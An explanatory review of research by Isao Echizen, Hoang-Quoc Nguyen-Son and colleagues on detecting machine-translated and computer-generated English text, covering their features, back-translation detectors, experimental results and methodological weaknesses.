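# Isao Echizen's group and the detection of computer-generated and machine-translated text

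## The researchers, the papers and the detection task

Isao Echizen is a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, where his laboratory works on the security of digital media. Between 2017 and 2019, he and his colleagues published several methods for deciding whether a person or a computer produced an English text. Most of these methods deal with machine-translated text, which translation software produces from a source in another language. Computer-generated text also includes the output of language models, which write by predicting likely next words. Hoang-Quoc Nguyen-Son, a former doctoral student of Echizen's, led the translation work and continued it at KDDI Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecommunications company.

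Isao Echizen worked at Hitachi's Systems Development Laboratory from 1997 to 2007 before moving to the National Institute of Informatics (NII), according to his official NII CV, *Isao Echizen*. He received his doctorate from Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2003 and became a full professor at NII in 2014. Since 2021 he has also directed NII's Global Research Center for Synthetic Media (the SynMedia Center), which works on generating and detecting artificial faces, voices, bodies and language.

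According to his web page, Nguyen-Son completed his doctorate under Echizen in 2015, held postdoctoral posts at NII and KDDI, and now works at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). His early papers were mostly about removing personal details from social-network posts. One from October 2015 instead addressed how to detect paraphrases, or passages with the same meaning, by matching identical phrases and similar words. Later work also matched similar words to detect translations.

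The laboratory also worked on detecting computer-generated images. In October 2015 Huy H. Nguyen, with Nguyen-Son and Echizen among his co-authors, published a method for telling computer-generated faces from natural ones, and in 2018 the group used a neural network to separate computer-generated images from photographs. Another 2018 paper described an attack that altered a computer-generated face so that a detector would miss it. Huy H. Nguyen also co-wrote two of the text papers.

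### The papers

The publications that matter here, in order:

- August 2017: Nguyen-Son and Echizen, *Detecting Computer-Generated Text Using Fluency and Noise Features*, on short messages. It appeared in *Computational Linguistics* (2018), a conference volume that Kôiti Hasida and Win Pa Pa edited.
- December 2017: Nguyen-Son, Tieu and colleagues, *Identifying Computer-Generated Text Using Statistical Analysis*, on whole books. The colleagues were Huy H. Nguyen, Junichi Yamagishi and Echizen.
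- December 2018: Nguyen-Son, Tieu and colleagues, *Identifying Computer-Translated Paragraphs using Coherence Features*, by the same five people.
- April 2019: Nguyen-Son, Tran and colleagues, *Detecting Machine-Translated Paragraphs by Matching Similar Words*. The colleagues were Seira Hidano and Shinsaku Kiyomoto, and all four authors were at KDDI Research.
- 2019: *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews*, on reviews that language models write and on how people and software can detect them. VoicePersonae's *Isao Echizen*, a research project's page about him, lists it among his papers.
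- October 2019: Nguyen-Son, Tran and colleagues, *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, by the April 2019 team.
- June 2021: *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, by the same team with Ishita Gupta.
- July 2023: Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, *VoteTRANS*, with Echizen as a co-author again.

Echizen is therefore not an author of the April 2019 coherence paper or of the two papers on back-translation, the technique of translating a text into another language and back. Nguyen-Son, rather than the laboratory, links these papers to the earlier work. He listed both NII and KDDI as his affiliations in a December 2018 paper, and he and his KDDI colleagues described its method in the April 2019 paper as the closest to their own.

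*VoteTRANS* addresses a related problem, detecting adversarial text, which someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier while keeping its meaning. In one example from Nguyen-Son and colleagues, a news item about a project to "test wireless public transport" is changed to "tryout radiocommunication public transport", and the classifier's label changes from science and technology to business. The detector has to detect the alteration, regardless of who or what wrote the original.

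### Why anyone would want a detector

The researchers' stated reasons for detecting such text changed over time. In August 2017, Nguyen-Son and Echizen were worried that computer-generated text makes web pages harder to read and degrades the text collections that researchers gather from the web. That December, Nguyen-Son and colleagues added concerns about advertisements that annoy customers, misleading political text, and fake scientific papers.

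Two large publishers, IEEE and Springer, had already withdrawn more than 120 papers generated by SCIgen, a program that assembles meaningless computer-science articles. The papers had supposedly passed peer review. Labbé, Labbé and Portet describe the case in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*.

The paragraph detectors were meant to address the risk that readers would misunderstand machine-translated text. In April 2019 Nguyen-Son and colleagues gave an example from a talk on online teaching. The speaker jokes that he never got back some of his homework from his undergraduate days, but Google's English translation of the German transcript reads "I still do not have some of my first chores back". A reader who knew the sentence was machine-translated would at least have reason to doubt the word "chores".

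By October 2019, Nguyen-Son and colleagues had named two adversaries who could misuse machine translation. A plagiarist can paraphrase someone else's text by translating it into another language and back, and a seller of fake reviews can turn one review into many by translating it through different languages.

These tasks are rather different. When the aim is to warn readers about bad translations, nobody is trying to hide the machine's work, and the warning is more useful the worse the translation is. A plagiarist will choose the best translator available and can edit the result. But the machine text in the translation experiments from August 2017 to October 2019 was Google's output, and the procedures included no step in which anyone edited it to escape detection. The researchers also did not test their 2017 detectors on political bots or SCIgen papers, although the titles of both papers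 that year refer to "computer-generated text". The experiments are therefore evidence about machine-translated text, and mostly about cases where nobody is trying to evade detection.

### How the experiments work

The researchers set up detection as a sorting problem in much the same way each time. They collect texts of known origin, half from people and half from a machine. Software then measures numerical features of each text, such as the number of idioms per word. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, looks for the combination of features that best separates the two groups. The researchers then test the classifier on texts kept out of its training, because a classifier can do very well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.

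The papers used standard classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines (which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups). The features were new in each paper. Until October 2019 these were internal features, measured from the suspect text alone. Back-translation gave the detector a second text to compare with the suspect text.

Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose a test has 100 human and 100 machine texts, and the classifier mislabels 10 of the human texts and 20 of the machine ones. It has labelled 170 of 200 correctly, so its accuracy is 85%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

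Those two kinds of error trade off against each other. Most classifiers give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. With a slightly lower threshold, the classifier in the example might wrongly flag 15 human texts and miss only 15 machine texts. Both error rates are then 15%, which is called the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better. When the two groups are the same size, accuracy at that threshold is 100% minus the EER, which is why the two measures usually lead to the same conclusions in these papers.

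Neither number applies directly to ordinary use, where the groups are rarely the same size. If the same detector, with its 15% error rates, checked 1,000 texts of which 100 were machine-translated, it would flag 85 of those and 135 of the 900 human texts. Most of the texts it flagged would therefore be human-written. That might be tolerable for a label on a web page, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a student of plagiarism.

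With only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, a single division into training and test sets can make the accuracy too high or too low by chance. The papers of December 2017, December 2018 and April 2019 use ten-fold cross-validation instead. The researchers split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. With 4,000 paragraphs, each round trains on 3,600 and tests on 400. The December 2017 experiment on Finnish had only 200 books, so each misclassified book lowers the accuracy by half a percentage point.

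The researchers tried several classifiers and highlighted the one that scored best on the same data. In April 2019 the full method's accuracy ranged from 84.1% to 87.0% depending on the classifier, and 87.0% was the headline figure. Even with cross-validation, choosing the best result this way probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly, though not by enough to change the comparison with older methods.

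The choice of texts matters more, because a classifier can score well just by recognizing the subject if the human and machine texts cover different subjects. Parallel data prevents this by pairing each human text with a machine text that has the same content. For the paragraph experiments, the researchers took English transcripts of TED talks (short public lectures) and used Google to translate the matching German transcripts into English. For the first experiment of October 2019, they did the same with 2,000 English-French sentence pairs from a European parallel corpus, and they put both members of each pair in the same set, either training or test. The December 2017 experiment on books lacked this control. It compared 100 English books with translations of 100 Finnish ones, so the two groups could differ in subject and author as well as in origin.

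Parallel data makes the task much harder. On the English-French sentences, Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that most older methods did little better than guessing, and the best reached 62.8%. They attribute this to the two versions sharing nearly all their meaning and many of their words, which leaves few differences for features based on word choice to detect.

The TED data has its own weakness. For the December 2018 paper, native German speakers had translated the English talks into German, and Google then translated them back. Any phrase missing from the "machine" paragraphs may therefore have been lost in the human translation. The human paragraphs were the original English, so a classifier trained on this data could be learning to tell translated English from original English, whether a person or a machine translated it. Nguyen-Son and colleagues seem to have seen the problem, since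 they planned to build a collection of English paragraphs that people had translated from other languages.

### The earlier methods

Several groups had already worked on detection. Nguyen-Son and his co-authors ran some of the older detectors on their own data to see whether the new features worked better.

They also discuss a detector from Microsoft Research Asia but left it out of their results tables. In *Machine Translation Detection from Monolingual Web-Text*, Arase and Zhou (2013) targeted what they called "phrase salad", a fault of the statistical translation systems of the time in which each phrase is fine by itself but the phrases do not fit together. Their detector checks how natural short runs of words are. It also looks for patterns with gaps in them, since people write "not only … but also" where a translation system might produce "after … after the".

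Yitong Li, Rui Wang and Hai Zhao (2015), in *A machine learning method to distinguish machine translation from human translation*, used parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammatical structure. They found that the trees of human sentences are more balanced between left and right branches than those of machine-translated sentences. Because a parse tree covers only one sentence, Nguyen-Son and his colleagues averaged the method's features over all the sentences to use it on books and paragraphs. This adaptation is reasonable, but it means the comparison tested the method on texts it was not designed for.

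The same goes for the SCIgen detector of Cyril and Dominique Labbé, which the December 2018 paper includes. It measures the distance between two texts by comparing how often each word occurs in them. The distance is 0 if they use the same words at the same frequencies and 1 if they have no words in common. A new text gets the label of its nearest neighbour. This works on SCIgen because the program fills in templates from a limited stock of phrases. Labbé and colleagues counted about 1,540 different words per 10,000 in SCIgen papers, against about 2,180 in real computer-science articles. A translation doesn't have such a limited vocabulary, and in parallel data its nearest neighbour may well be the human version of the same passage. The detector came last in the December 2018 comparison.

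The fairest comparison was probably with the method that Aharoni, Koppel and Goldberg (2014) built for translated text in general, described in *Automatic detection of machine translated text and translation quality estimation*. It combines short sequences of word classes (an adjective followed by a noun, say) with counts of function words, the small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", which machine translations tend to overuse. They also found that a classifier's accuracy depends strongly on translation quality, with worse translations being easier to detect. They used this to grade translation systems without a human translation to compare against. It also implies that detection features based on a translation system's mistakes should become less useful as the system improves.

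## Detection from word use and coherence

Nguyen-Son and Echizen designed their August 2017 method for tweets, where people and translation software tend to make different mistakes. People write "gonna" or leave out letters, while translation software leaves some words untranslated. Their method measures such words, which they call "noise", and combines the results with measures of fluency, meaning how naturally the words follow each other.

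The fluency part starts with N-grams, runs of N consecutive words. The classifier receives every word, pair of words and triple in a message and learns which are typical of each group. The software also looks up the message's phrases of up to five words in Web 1T, a very large table of phrase counts, and averages the counts for each phrase length. One translated message begins "Euguenio mena I forget that weon". Web 1T has no entry for "Euguenio", so every phrase containing that name counts as zero and lowers the averages.

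For the noise part, the software sets aside names, links and hashtags, then counts spoken forms using a dictionary of 41,181 entries. Any remaining word that isn't in a standard English dictionary gets an edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that would turn it into a dictionary word. "Doesnt" has a distance of one, so it looks like a person's typing mistake. "Tortuguitas" has a distance of four, so it looks like a word that machine translation left untranslated. But it may be the name of a town near Buenos Aires, which a person writing in English would spell the same way.

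The test used 1,000 English tweets and 1,000 Spanish ones that Google had translated into English. According to the results in Hasida and Pa's volume, the full method reached 80.35% accuracy, with an equal error rate of 19.44%. Word N-grams alone reached 78.45%. Adding the Web 1T counts raised this to 78.90%, and adding noise completed the method and gave 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Noise alone reached only 64.30%, partly because some messages contain no spoken forms. Results for Dutch, French and Italian tweets ranged from 76.35% to 82.25%.

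These tweets were not parallel data, and English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users write about different people, places and events. Some of the 78.45% may therefore reflect differences in topic.

### Zipf's law and the book detector

Noise words are of little use in published books because an editor or spelling checker has usually removed them. Nguyen-Son and colleagues raised this objection to the August method in December 2017, and for books they used statistics of the whole vocabulary instead.

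They started from Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency in a text tends to be proportional to 1/r, where r is the word's frequency rank. The most common word therefore tends to occur about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third.

The software reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "has" and "had" both count as "have". It counts these forms, ranks them from most to least common, and plots the logarithm of each count against the logarithm of its rank. A text that followed Zipf's law exactly would give a straight line with a slope of −1. The software fits a straight line to the actual points and records three features:

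- the slope of the line
- R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for
- a cost value, which is half the average squared vertical distance between the points and the line.

In the paper's example, the slope is −1.22 for an original English book and −1.35 for a translated one. On a line with slope a, the frequency at rank r is r^a times the frequency at rank 1. At rank 10, this gives about 6.0% of the top word's frequency for the original (10^−1.22) and about 4.5% for the translation (10^−1.35). Zipf's law gives 10%. At rank 100, the figures for the two books are 0.36% and 0.20%. The steeper line means that the most common words make up a larger share of the translation.

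Four more features count entries from fixed lists: about 5,000 idioms, 600 clichés, 1,500 archaic words such as "thou", and 4,000 Yorkshire dialect expressions. The archaic list came from a Shakespeare study guide. The software divides each count by the number of words in the book, so long and short books are comparable.

The last two features are meant to measure consistency. One is the number of phrasal verbs per word. A parser picks out verbs with a particle, as in "called the soccer game off", and ignores ordinary prepositions, as in "walked across the square". Nguyen-Son and his co-authors expected translation software to use plain verbs such as "cancel" more often than phrasal verbs. The other is the number of coreference links, which connect expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Nader" and a later "he".

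Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested the detector on 100 English books and 100 Finnish books translated by Google, all from Project Gutenberg. With all nine features, it misclassified four of the 200 books, for an accuracy of 98.0%, and had an equal error rate of 2.9%. Accuracy was lower for books translated from French (87.5%) and Dutch (83.0%).

Zipf's law is the paper's main idea, but the Zipf slope contributed little to this. Alone, it reached an accuracy of 53.5% to 58.5%, depending on the classifier, which is not much better than guessing. The cost value did better, at about 74%. The detector depended mostly on archaic words, which alone reached up to 89.0%. Leaving out all three Zipf features lowered the accuracy of the full method from 98.0% to 97.0%, a difference of two books.

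It's hard to tell why the English books had more archaic words. Nguyen-Son and his co-authors concluded that translation software prefers simple words, and noted that all the books were released between 2003 and 2005. But those are presumably the dates when Project Gutenberg posted the books, since the library mostly carries works old enough to be out of copyright. If the English set contained more early drama or poetry than the Finnish set, archaic words would separate the two sets even if the translations were perfect. However, Google may well turn old-fashioned Finnish into modern English, which would be a real trace of machine translation.

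Without parallel data, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Accuracy may also have been lower for French and Dutch because Google translated those languages better, or because the mix of books was different. A cleaner test would compare human and machine translations of the same novels.

### Matching words across a paragraph

The paragraph detectors did use parallel data, namely the TED talks and Google's translations of their German versions. They are based on the idea that a person tends to keep to the same or closely related words through a paragraph, while a machine translation switches between near-synonyms. In the talk on online teaching, the speaker uses "exercises" in two nearby sentences, but the translation has "exercises" in one and "tasks" in the other.

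Nguyen-Son and colleagues turned this idea into a score in December 2018. The software takes two sentences and one pair of word classes, for instance plural nouns with plural nouns, and ignores all other words. It then pairs the remaining words, each with at most one partner, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It measures similarity with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a network by meaning. Identical words have a similarity of 1, and the value falls as the path between two words gets longer, so "exercises" and "tasks" have a similarity of 0.25. The score for the two sentences is the average similarity of the paired words.

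A penalty then lowers the score if one sentence has more unmatched words than the other:

penalty = 0.5 × (difference in unmatched words ÷ words in the longer list)³

final score = average similarity × (1 − penalty)

In the paper's example, one sentence has the adjectives "third" and "instant" and the other has only "instant". The two uses of "instant" match perfectly, leaving "third" unmatched. The difference in unmatched words is 1 and the longer list has 2 words, so the penalty should be 0.5 × (1/2)³ = 0.0625 and the final score 0.9375. The paper prints 0.125 and 0.875, apparently because the calculation left out the factor of 0.5. This error affects the results only if the software also contained it.

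The software averages the scores over all pairs of sentences (91 pairs in a 14-sentence paragraph). It repeats this for 990 pairs of word classes, and the classifier uses the resulting scores as its features. On 2,000 pairs of paragraphs, Nguyen-Son and colleagues reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the best earlier method, by Aharoni and colleagues.

The five most useful pairs of word classes all involved "-ing" verbs. One possible reason is that German has no regular equivalent of the English progressive. The speaker says "Your computer is grading all the exercises", while Google's version reads "The computer evaluates all tasks". The human translation into German would normally have removed the "-ing" form, so the classifier may have been partly detecting that step rather than Google's translation into English.

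In April 2019 Nguyen-Son and colleagues made two main changes. They compared words within a sentence as well as across sentences, and they replaced WordNet with GloVe. GloVe represents each of 400,000 words as a list of 300 numbers. Words used in similar contexts usually have lists that are close together, and identical words have a distance of 0. "Grading" and "grades" in the original talk are 5.2 apart, while "evaluates" and "rates" in the translation are 6.7 apart. For each word, the software keeps only the closest match in a given word class. It then calculates the mean and variance of the distances for each of 1,035 pairs of word classes, which gives 2,070 features.

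Accuracy rose to 87.0%, against 72.4% for the 2018 method on the same data. It was 89.2% for Dutch and 97.9% for Japanese.

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with coherence. The software treats punctuation marks as word classes, and three of the five most useful pairs involved the colon. The best pair, the colon with the word "to", reached 72.0% by itself, about as much as the whole 2018 method. But the distance between "to" and a colon is the same in every paragraph, so the classifier can learn little from it except whether the paragraph contains a colon. (The standard English word-class labels put semicolons and dashes in the same class, so those may matter too.)

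Nguyen-Son and colleagues noticed that colons are rare in machine-translated text and suggested that translation software should use more of them for clarity. A simpler possible explanation for their rarity is that the human translators had already left them out of the German transcripts. In either case, adding colons to machine-translated text could help it evade this detector.

The Japanese result has a similar weakness. The translation was worse. For example, "The third idea that we have" became "The idea of the third eye". But the sample that Nguyen-Son and his co-authors print also has almost no full stops, perhaps because the Japanese transcript left them out. A classifier that uses punctuation could easily recognize such text, however coherent it was.

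### Shorter texts and parallel data

The later papers used the earlier detectors for comparison, so the book detector was also tested on much shorter texts. Its accuracy on the TED paragraphs was 64.8% to 66.9%, depending on the experiment and the classifier. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, then tested it on film reviews and news sentences of about 20 words, where it did little better than guessing. The April 2019 coherence detector also did far worse on these short texts than on paragraphs.

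The table also includes the older parse-tree method because the researchers ran it on every kind of text. The ranges cover different languages, classifiers and translation systems.

| Texts | Parallel data | Book detector | Parse trees | Coherence detector, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | No | Not tested | 57.7–73.4% | Not tested |
| Books | No | 83.0–98.0% | 76.5–79.5% | Not tested |
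| TED paragraphs, from German | Yes | 64.8–66.9% | 66.2–67.9% | 84.1–87.0% |
| Single sentences | Yes | 51.5–55.3% | 53.6–58.3% | 55.0–62.4% |

Length is an obvious reason for the fall. In a sentence of 20 words, nearly every word occurs once, so there is no meaningful frequency curve to fit, and most sentences contain no idioms or archaic words. Nguyen-Son and colleagues gave a similar explanation in October 2019, when the book detector came last in their test on single sentences. They added that coherence is a property of paragraphs, which would explain why the coherence detector also did worse.

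When the researchers moved from books to paragraphs, they also switched to parallel data, so the fall from 98.0% to about 65% does not measure the effect of length alone.

The parse-tree results suggest that parallel data has an effect separate from that of text length. The method reached 57.7% to 73.4% on tweets, which are also short but were not parallel, and only 53.6% to 58.3% on parallel sentences. The comparison is rough because the source languages differed and translation software improved between 2017 and 2021. A test on parallel books, or on paragraphs about different subjects, would separate the two effects better, but the papers include neither.

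### Zipf's law and language models

A language model can write an essay directly in English, so a detector can't rely on translation mistakes, but the distribution of the model's words might still differ from a person's. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii (2025), in *Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts*, tested this on two collections of essays. The first has 800 essays by students and 800 by Nous-Hermes-Llama2, a small, freely available model, all answering one assignment to write a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers. The second has 1,000 school and university essays and 1,000 that ChatGPT wrote from prompts based on them.

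They fitted a more flexible version of Zipf's law, in which frequency is proportional to 1/(r + b)^a. A larger exponent a means that frequency falls more steeply, like a more negative slope in the book detector. On the letters, the exponent was 1.235 for the students and 1.035 for the model. In the second collection, it was 1.085 for the students and 1.403 for ChatGPT. The curve for computer-generated text was flatter than the curve for human text in one collection and steeper in the other, so no single rule about the exponent would work for both.

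These exponents aren't directly comparable with the −1.22 and −1.35 of the 2017 books. The 2025 fit gives the most common words the most weight, whereas the book detector weights every distinct word equally, and most distinct words in a book are rare. When Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii fitted the rarer words separately, the model's letters did have the steeper curve (an exponent of 2.41, against 1.59 for the students), which agrees with the 2017 example. But in the second collection, the exponent for rare words was 1.5 for both groups.

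The share of uncommon words was just as unreliable. Words outside the 1,000 most common made up an average of 10.4% of the students' letters and 4.4% of the model's. In the second collection, the averages were 30.4% and 29%. A classifier using only this share was 83.5% accurate on the letters but 51.3% accurate on the second collection.

Adding five more features raised the accuracy to 98.5% for the letters and 86.2% for the other essays. The features were the frequencies of "the", "and", "you" and "are", and the share of distinct words that occur only once. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii picked the four words because their frequencies differed in the letters, so the 86.2% is probably the better guide to how well the method works elsewhere, though it comes from a classifier that they trained on the other essays. "You" had by far the largest weight for the letters, perhaps because students addressed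 their readers directly, and almost none for the other essays.

Spelling mistakes also helped to separate the letters, much as noise words had helped with the tweets in 2017. In the most extreme letter, 57.6% of the words were uncommon, mainly because the student had misspelled them ("I aegre waf the evansmant"). But of 20 letters that Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii chose at random, 17 had mistakes in no more than 4% of their words, so spelling probably explains only part of the difference. Still, using a spelling checker would make a student's letter look slightly more like a language model's to this kind of classifier.

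## Detection by translating the text again

In October 2019, Nguyen-Son and his KDDI colleagues introduced a detector that translates the suspect text into another language and back, then measures how much it has changed. Text that came from the same translator should change very little. They took this approach because features of the text alone had worked poorly on single sentences.

A text tends to change less each time the same system processes it, which is called saturation. Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared this to adjusting the contrast of an image, where the first adjustment makes a large difference and repeating it makes a much smaller one. Their main example is a sentence from the European Parliament. The human version ends "I will be happy to present our viewpoint to you". After Google translates it into French and back, it ends "I will be pleased to present our point of view".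 Earlier in the sentence, "When" becomes "Once" and "suitable" becomes "appropriate". A second round trip only changes "pleased" back to "happy", and a third changes nothing.

The machine version is Google's English translation of the same sentence in French. It ends "I will be happy to share our views", and translating it into French and back changes only its first word, from "When" to "Once".

A likely reason is that the translator has a usual English wording for each French phrase. "Suitable" and "appropriate" can both become the same French word, which the translator then turns back into "appropriate". Machine-translated text already consists largely of these usual wordings, so translating it into French and back again leaves most of it unchanged.

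### BLEU and the 2019 detector

The detector uses BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts, to quantify how much the text changed. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues presented it in *BLEU* as a quick and cheap substitute for human judges of translation quality. BLEU normally compares a machine translation with a human one, but the detector uses it to compare the suspect text with its own back-translation.

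The simplest BLEU score is the share of words in one text that also occur in the other. The machine sentence has 25 words and 24 of them come back, so its score is 0.96. The human sentence scored 0.73. (Counting by hand gives 21 words out of 28, or 0.75, so the software probably split the text into words slightly differently.)

BLEU also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. These are more sensitive to word order, and one changed word in the middle of a sentence breaks four different four-word runs. A cumulative score then combines the scores for all lengths up to N:

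cumulative score = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the score for single words, p₂ is the score for word pairs, and so on. The length penalty lowers the result when the scored text is shorter than the text it is compared with. The detector gives an ordinary classifier seven features, which are the four individual scores and the three cumulative scores for N = 2, 3 and 4.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran the main test on their 2,000 English-French pairs from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They trained the detector on 2,800 of the 4,000 human and machine sentences and tested it on the other 1,200. It reached 75.0% accuracy with French as the round-trip language, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier method.

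With Spanish instead of French, accuracy fell to between 63.8% and 65.6%, depending on the classifier. The best classifier labeled about 34 more of the 1,200 sentences correctly than the earlier method did. Most of the improvement therefore depended on knowing which language the text came from.

The detector did better on text that had already been translated into another language and back, as a plagiarist or fake reviewer might do. The researchers took 2,000 sentences from English film reviews and had Google translate them into French and back. Accuracy was 83.4% when the detector also translated through French and up to 71.0% when it used Spanish, while the best earlier method reached 66.7%. The high score with French makes sense because the detector repeats the process that produced the machine text. Accuracy might have been higher without reviews like "Cool.", which offer almost nothing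 to measure.

Language mattered even more when the machine reviews had been translated through Japanese. The detector reached 80.6% with Japanese but 65.2% with Chinese, slightly below the best earlier method's 66.1%. Nguyen-Son and colleagues concluded that their detectors work well even when the language is unknown, which the Spanish result on reviews supports reasonably well but the Chinese result does not.

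### Who wrote the human sentences?

Many of the people who wrote the English side of Europarl were translators. Ozdowska and Way (2009), in *Optimal Bilingual Data for French–English PB-SMT*, counted the original languages of 1,391,222 English-French sentence pairs. They found that 17% were originally English, 12% were originally French, 51% came from a third language, and 20% were of unknown origin. If the 2019 sample had the same mix, about 340 to 735 of its 2,000 human sentences were originally English.

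Even those are not quite ordinary English writing. According to *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn, 2015), members of the Parliament edit the transcripts of their speeches before translators work on them, and many choose to speak English although it often isn't their first language.

This experiment is better than the earlier ones on TED talks in one way. Most of the human sentences are also translations, so a classifier could gain much less by distinguishing original English from translated English.

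The mix may also have made the task harder. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) compares original Chinese with Chinese that people had translated from English. The translated Chinese had a less varied vocabulary, and translation systems scored better on it. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) also gives evidence that translated source texts inflate these scores. If human-translated English is also easier for Google's system, the text will change less on the round trip and look more like machine output.

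Human-translated text still changes when it is translated again, though. In *Lost in Translationese*, Wein and Schneider (2023) used different translation software to translate 1,000 human-translated Europarl sentences into French and back. The ratio of distinct words to total words fell from 0.0890 to 0.0850, and the number of linking phrases such as "furthermore" rose from 461 to 483. Both changes make the text more typical of a translation.

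Google may also have trained its translator on Europarl. Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023) expected a translator's output to be closer to human translations it had trained on, which would make detection harder. They chose their data for *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios* to avoid this problem.

British spellings, by contrast, make detection easier if they are common in the human half of the data. The human sentence in the example has "finalised", and Google returns "finalized". BLEU counts this as a changed word, although it reflects British spelling rather than human authorship.

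It's hard to tell which effect is larger. A good check would be to convert all the spelling to one standard and report accuracy separately for sentences originally written in English. The film reviews probably avoid most of these problems, and accuracy was higher on them, but their machine versions had also been translated twice instead of once.

### TSRT: choosing among several detectors

The lower accuracy with Spanish was a practical problem, because someone checking a suspicious text usually doesn't know which language it came from or which translator produced it. In 2021, Nguyen-Son and colleagues proposed TSRT ("text similarity with round-trip translation"), a detector that tries several possible languages and translators.

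The paper compares texts by edit distance, counted in words instead of letters. In its example, Google's translation of a Russian sentence ends "suddenly take on tremendous significance". Translating this into Russian and back changes only one word, "tremendous" to "great", so the distance is 1. The same process changes 5 words in the human version.

With German, the result is reversed. The machine sentence changes by 6 words and the human one by 4. A detector that used German and assumed that machine text changes less would get both sentences wrong.

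TSRT therefore has a separate subclassifier for each combination of translator and language, such as Google and Russian. Each subclassifier is a copy of BERT, a language model from Google that researchers can train further to sort texts. They train it on human texts, machine texts and the back-translations of both. When a suspect text arrives, the software takes three steps:

1. It sends the text on a round trip through every combination it has.
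2. It measures the edit distance between the text and each back-translation.
3. It gives the text to the subclassifier for the combination with the smallest distance.

The distance only selects the subclassifier, which then decides whether the text is human or machine-translated.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested this on film reviews averaging 19 words, using Google and Fairseq, a translation system from Facebook. On reviews that Google had translated into Russian and back, TSRT scored 90.2% when trained on that combination of translator and language, compared with 86.4% for the 2019 detector and 85.2% for BERT without back-translations. TSRT also came first on the other four combinations, though with Fairseq and German it beat the 2019 detector by only 1.4 percentage points. It did better on longer reviews, scoring 97.0% on those of 30 words or more and 83.3% on those under 10.

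People did far worse. The researchers asked 14 raters to decide whether each of 100 of the reviews was original or translated. Their average accuracy was 53.3%, with 55.0% for the six native speakers and 52.0% for the others. The raters also barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the native speakers scored 0.13 and the others −0.07. The group was small and the texts were short, but most readers would probably not notice this kind of machine text unaided.

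The researchers also measured how often the edit distance identified the right combination of translation system and language. It was right 93.3% of the time between Google and Fairseq, and 85.6% of the time between Russian and German. A BERT classifier trained to make the same choices was right 63.4% and 70.0% of the time, respectively.

### How strange was the "strange" translator?

The paper's main claim is that TSRT reaches 86.9% accuracy on "a translated text from a strange translator", compared with 77.9% for existing detectors. But TSRT had trained on the translator and language in the test, so the result does not show that it can handle unseen generators, meaning translators or language models absent from the detector's training data.

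All the detectors faced reviews that Google had translated through Russian. The rivals trained either on Google with German or on Fairseq with Russian, so the test combination really was new to them. TSRT trained on one of those combinations plus Google with Russian. Nguyen-Son and colleagues state this openly, and their further tests allow a fairer comparison:

| Training data | TSRT, tested on Google-Russian | BERT, tested on Google-Russian |
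|---|---|---|
| Google-Russian | 90.2% | 85.2% |
| Google-German | 73.4% | 77.9% |
| Fairseq-Russian | 70.2% | 75.5% |
| Fairseq-German | 66.6% | Not reported |
| Google-Russian and one other | 86.6–86.9% | Not reported |
| All four | 81.5% | Not reported |

When neither method had been trained on the test combination, BERT alone did better, by 4.5 points in one case and 5.3 in the other. The example with German suggests that back-translation can make detection worse in such cases because an unfamiliar translator's output changes more. A subclassifier trained on machine text that changes little may then misclassify that output as human writing.

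TSRT was not compared with a BERT classifier trained on the same combined data. BERT reached 85.2% with Google-Russian data alone, so TSRT's advantage would probably be much smaller than nine points if both had the same training data.

TSRT can pick a suitable detector from a known set. This is useful if most people in a region use a few translators and languages, the situation Nguyen-Son and colleagues had in mind. However, four combinations require eight translations of every suspect text, and accuracy fell from 90.2% with one combination to 81.5% with four, presumably because the software chose the wrong subclassifier more often.

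### Unseen translators since 2021

Later detectors have had the same difficulty with unfamiliar translators. Chichirau and colleagues report that a classifier trained on Google's translations from German was 65.6% accurate on new Google translations but 57.4% accurate on DeepL's. A classifier trained on DeepL's translations lost less accuracy, falling from 66.9% on DeepL to 64.8% on Google. Giving the Google-trained classifier the German source text as well raised its accuracy on Google to 72.3%, but it still fell to 63.8% on DeepL.

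They also checked whether the translators had changed, because an updated translator could amount to a new one for back-translation. Both services translated the same German texts almost identically in November 2021 and April 2023, with BLEU scores above 98 out of 100. A detector would not have needed retraining because of translator updates, at least over that period.

Most of the translators in the most recent test are general-purpose language models. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, trained classifiers on the output of four freely available systems, then tested them on translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On English legislative sentences, one classifier detected 76% of translations from the systems in its training data and 67% of those from the three new models. On passages of up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words),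 the rates rose to 94% and 85%, but the gap was still nine points.

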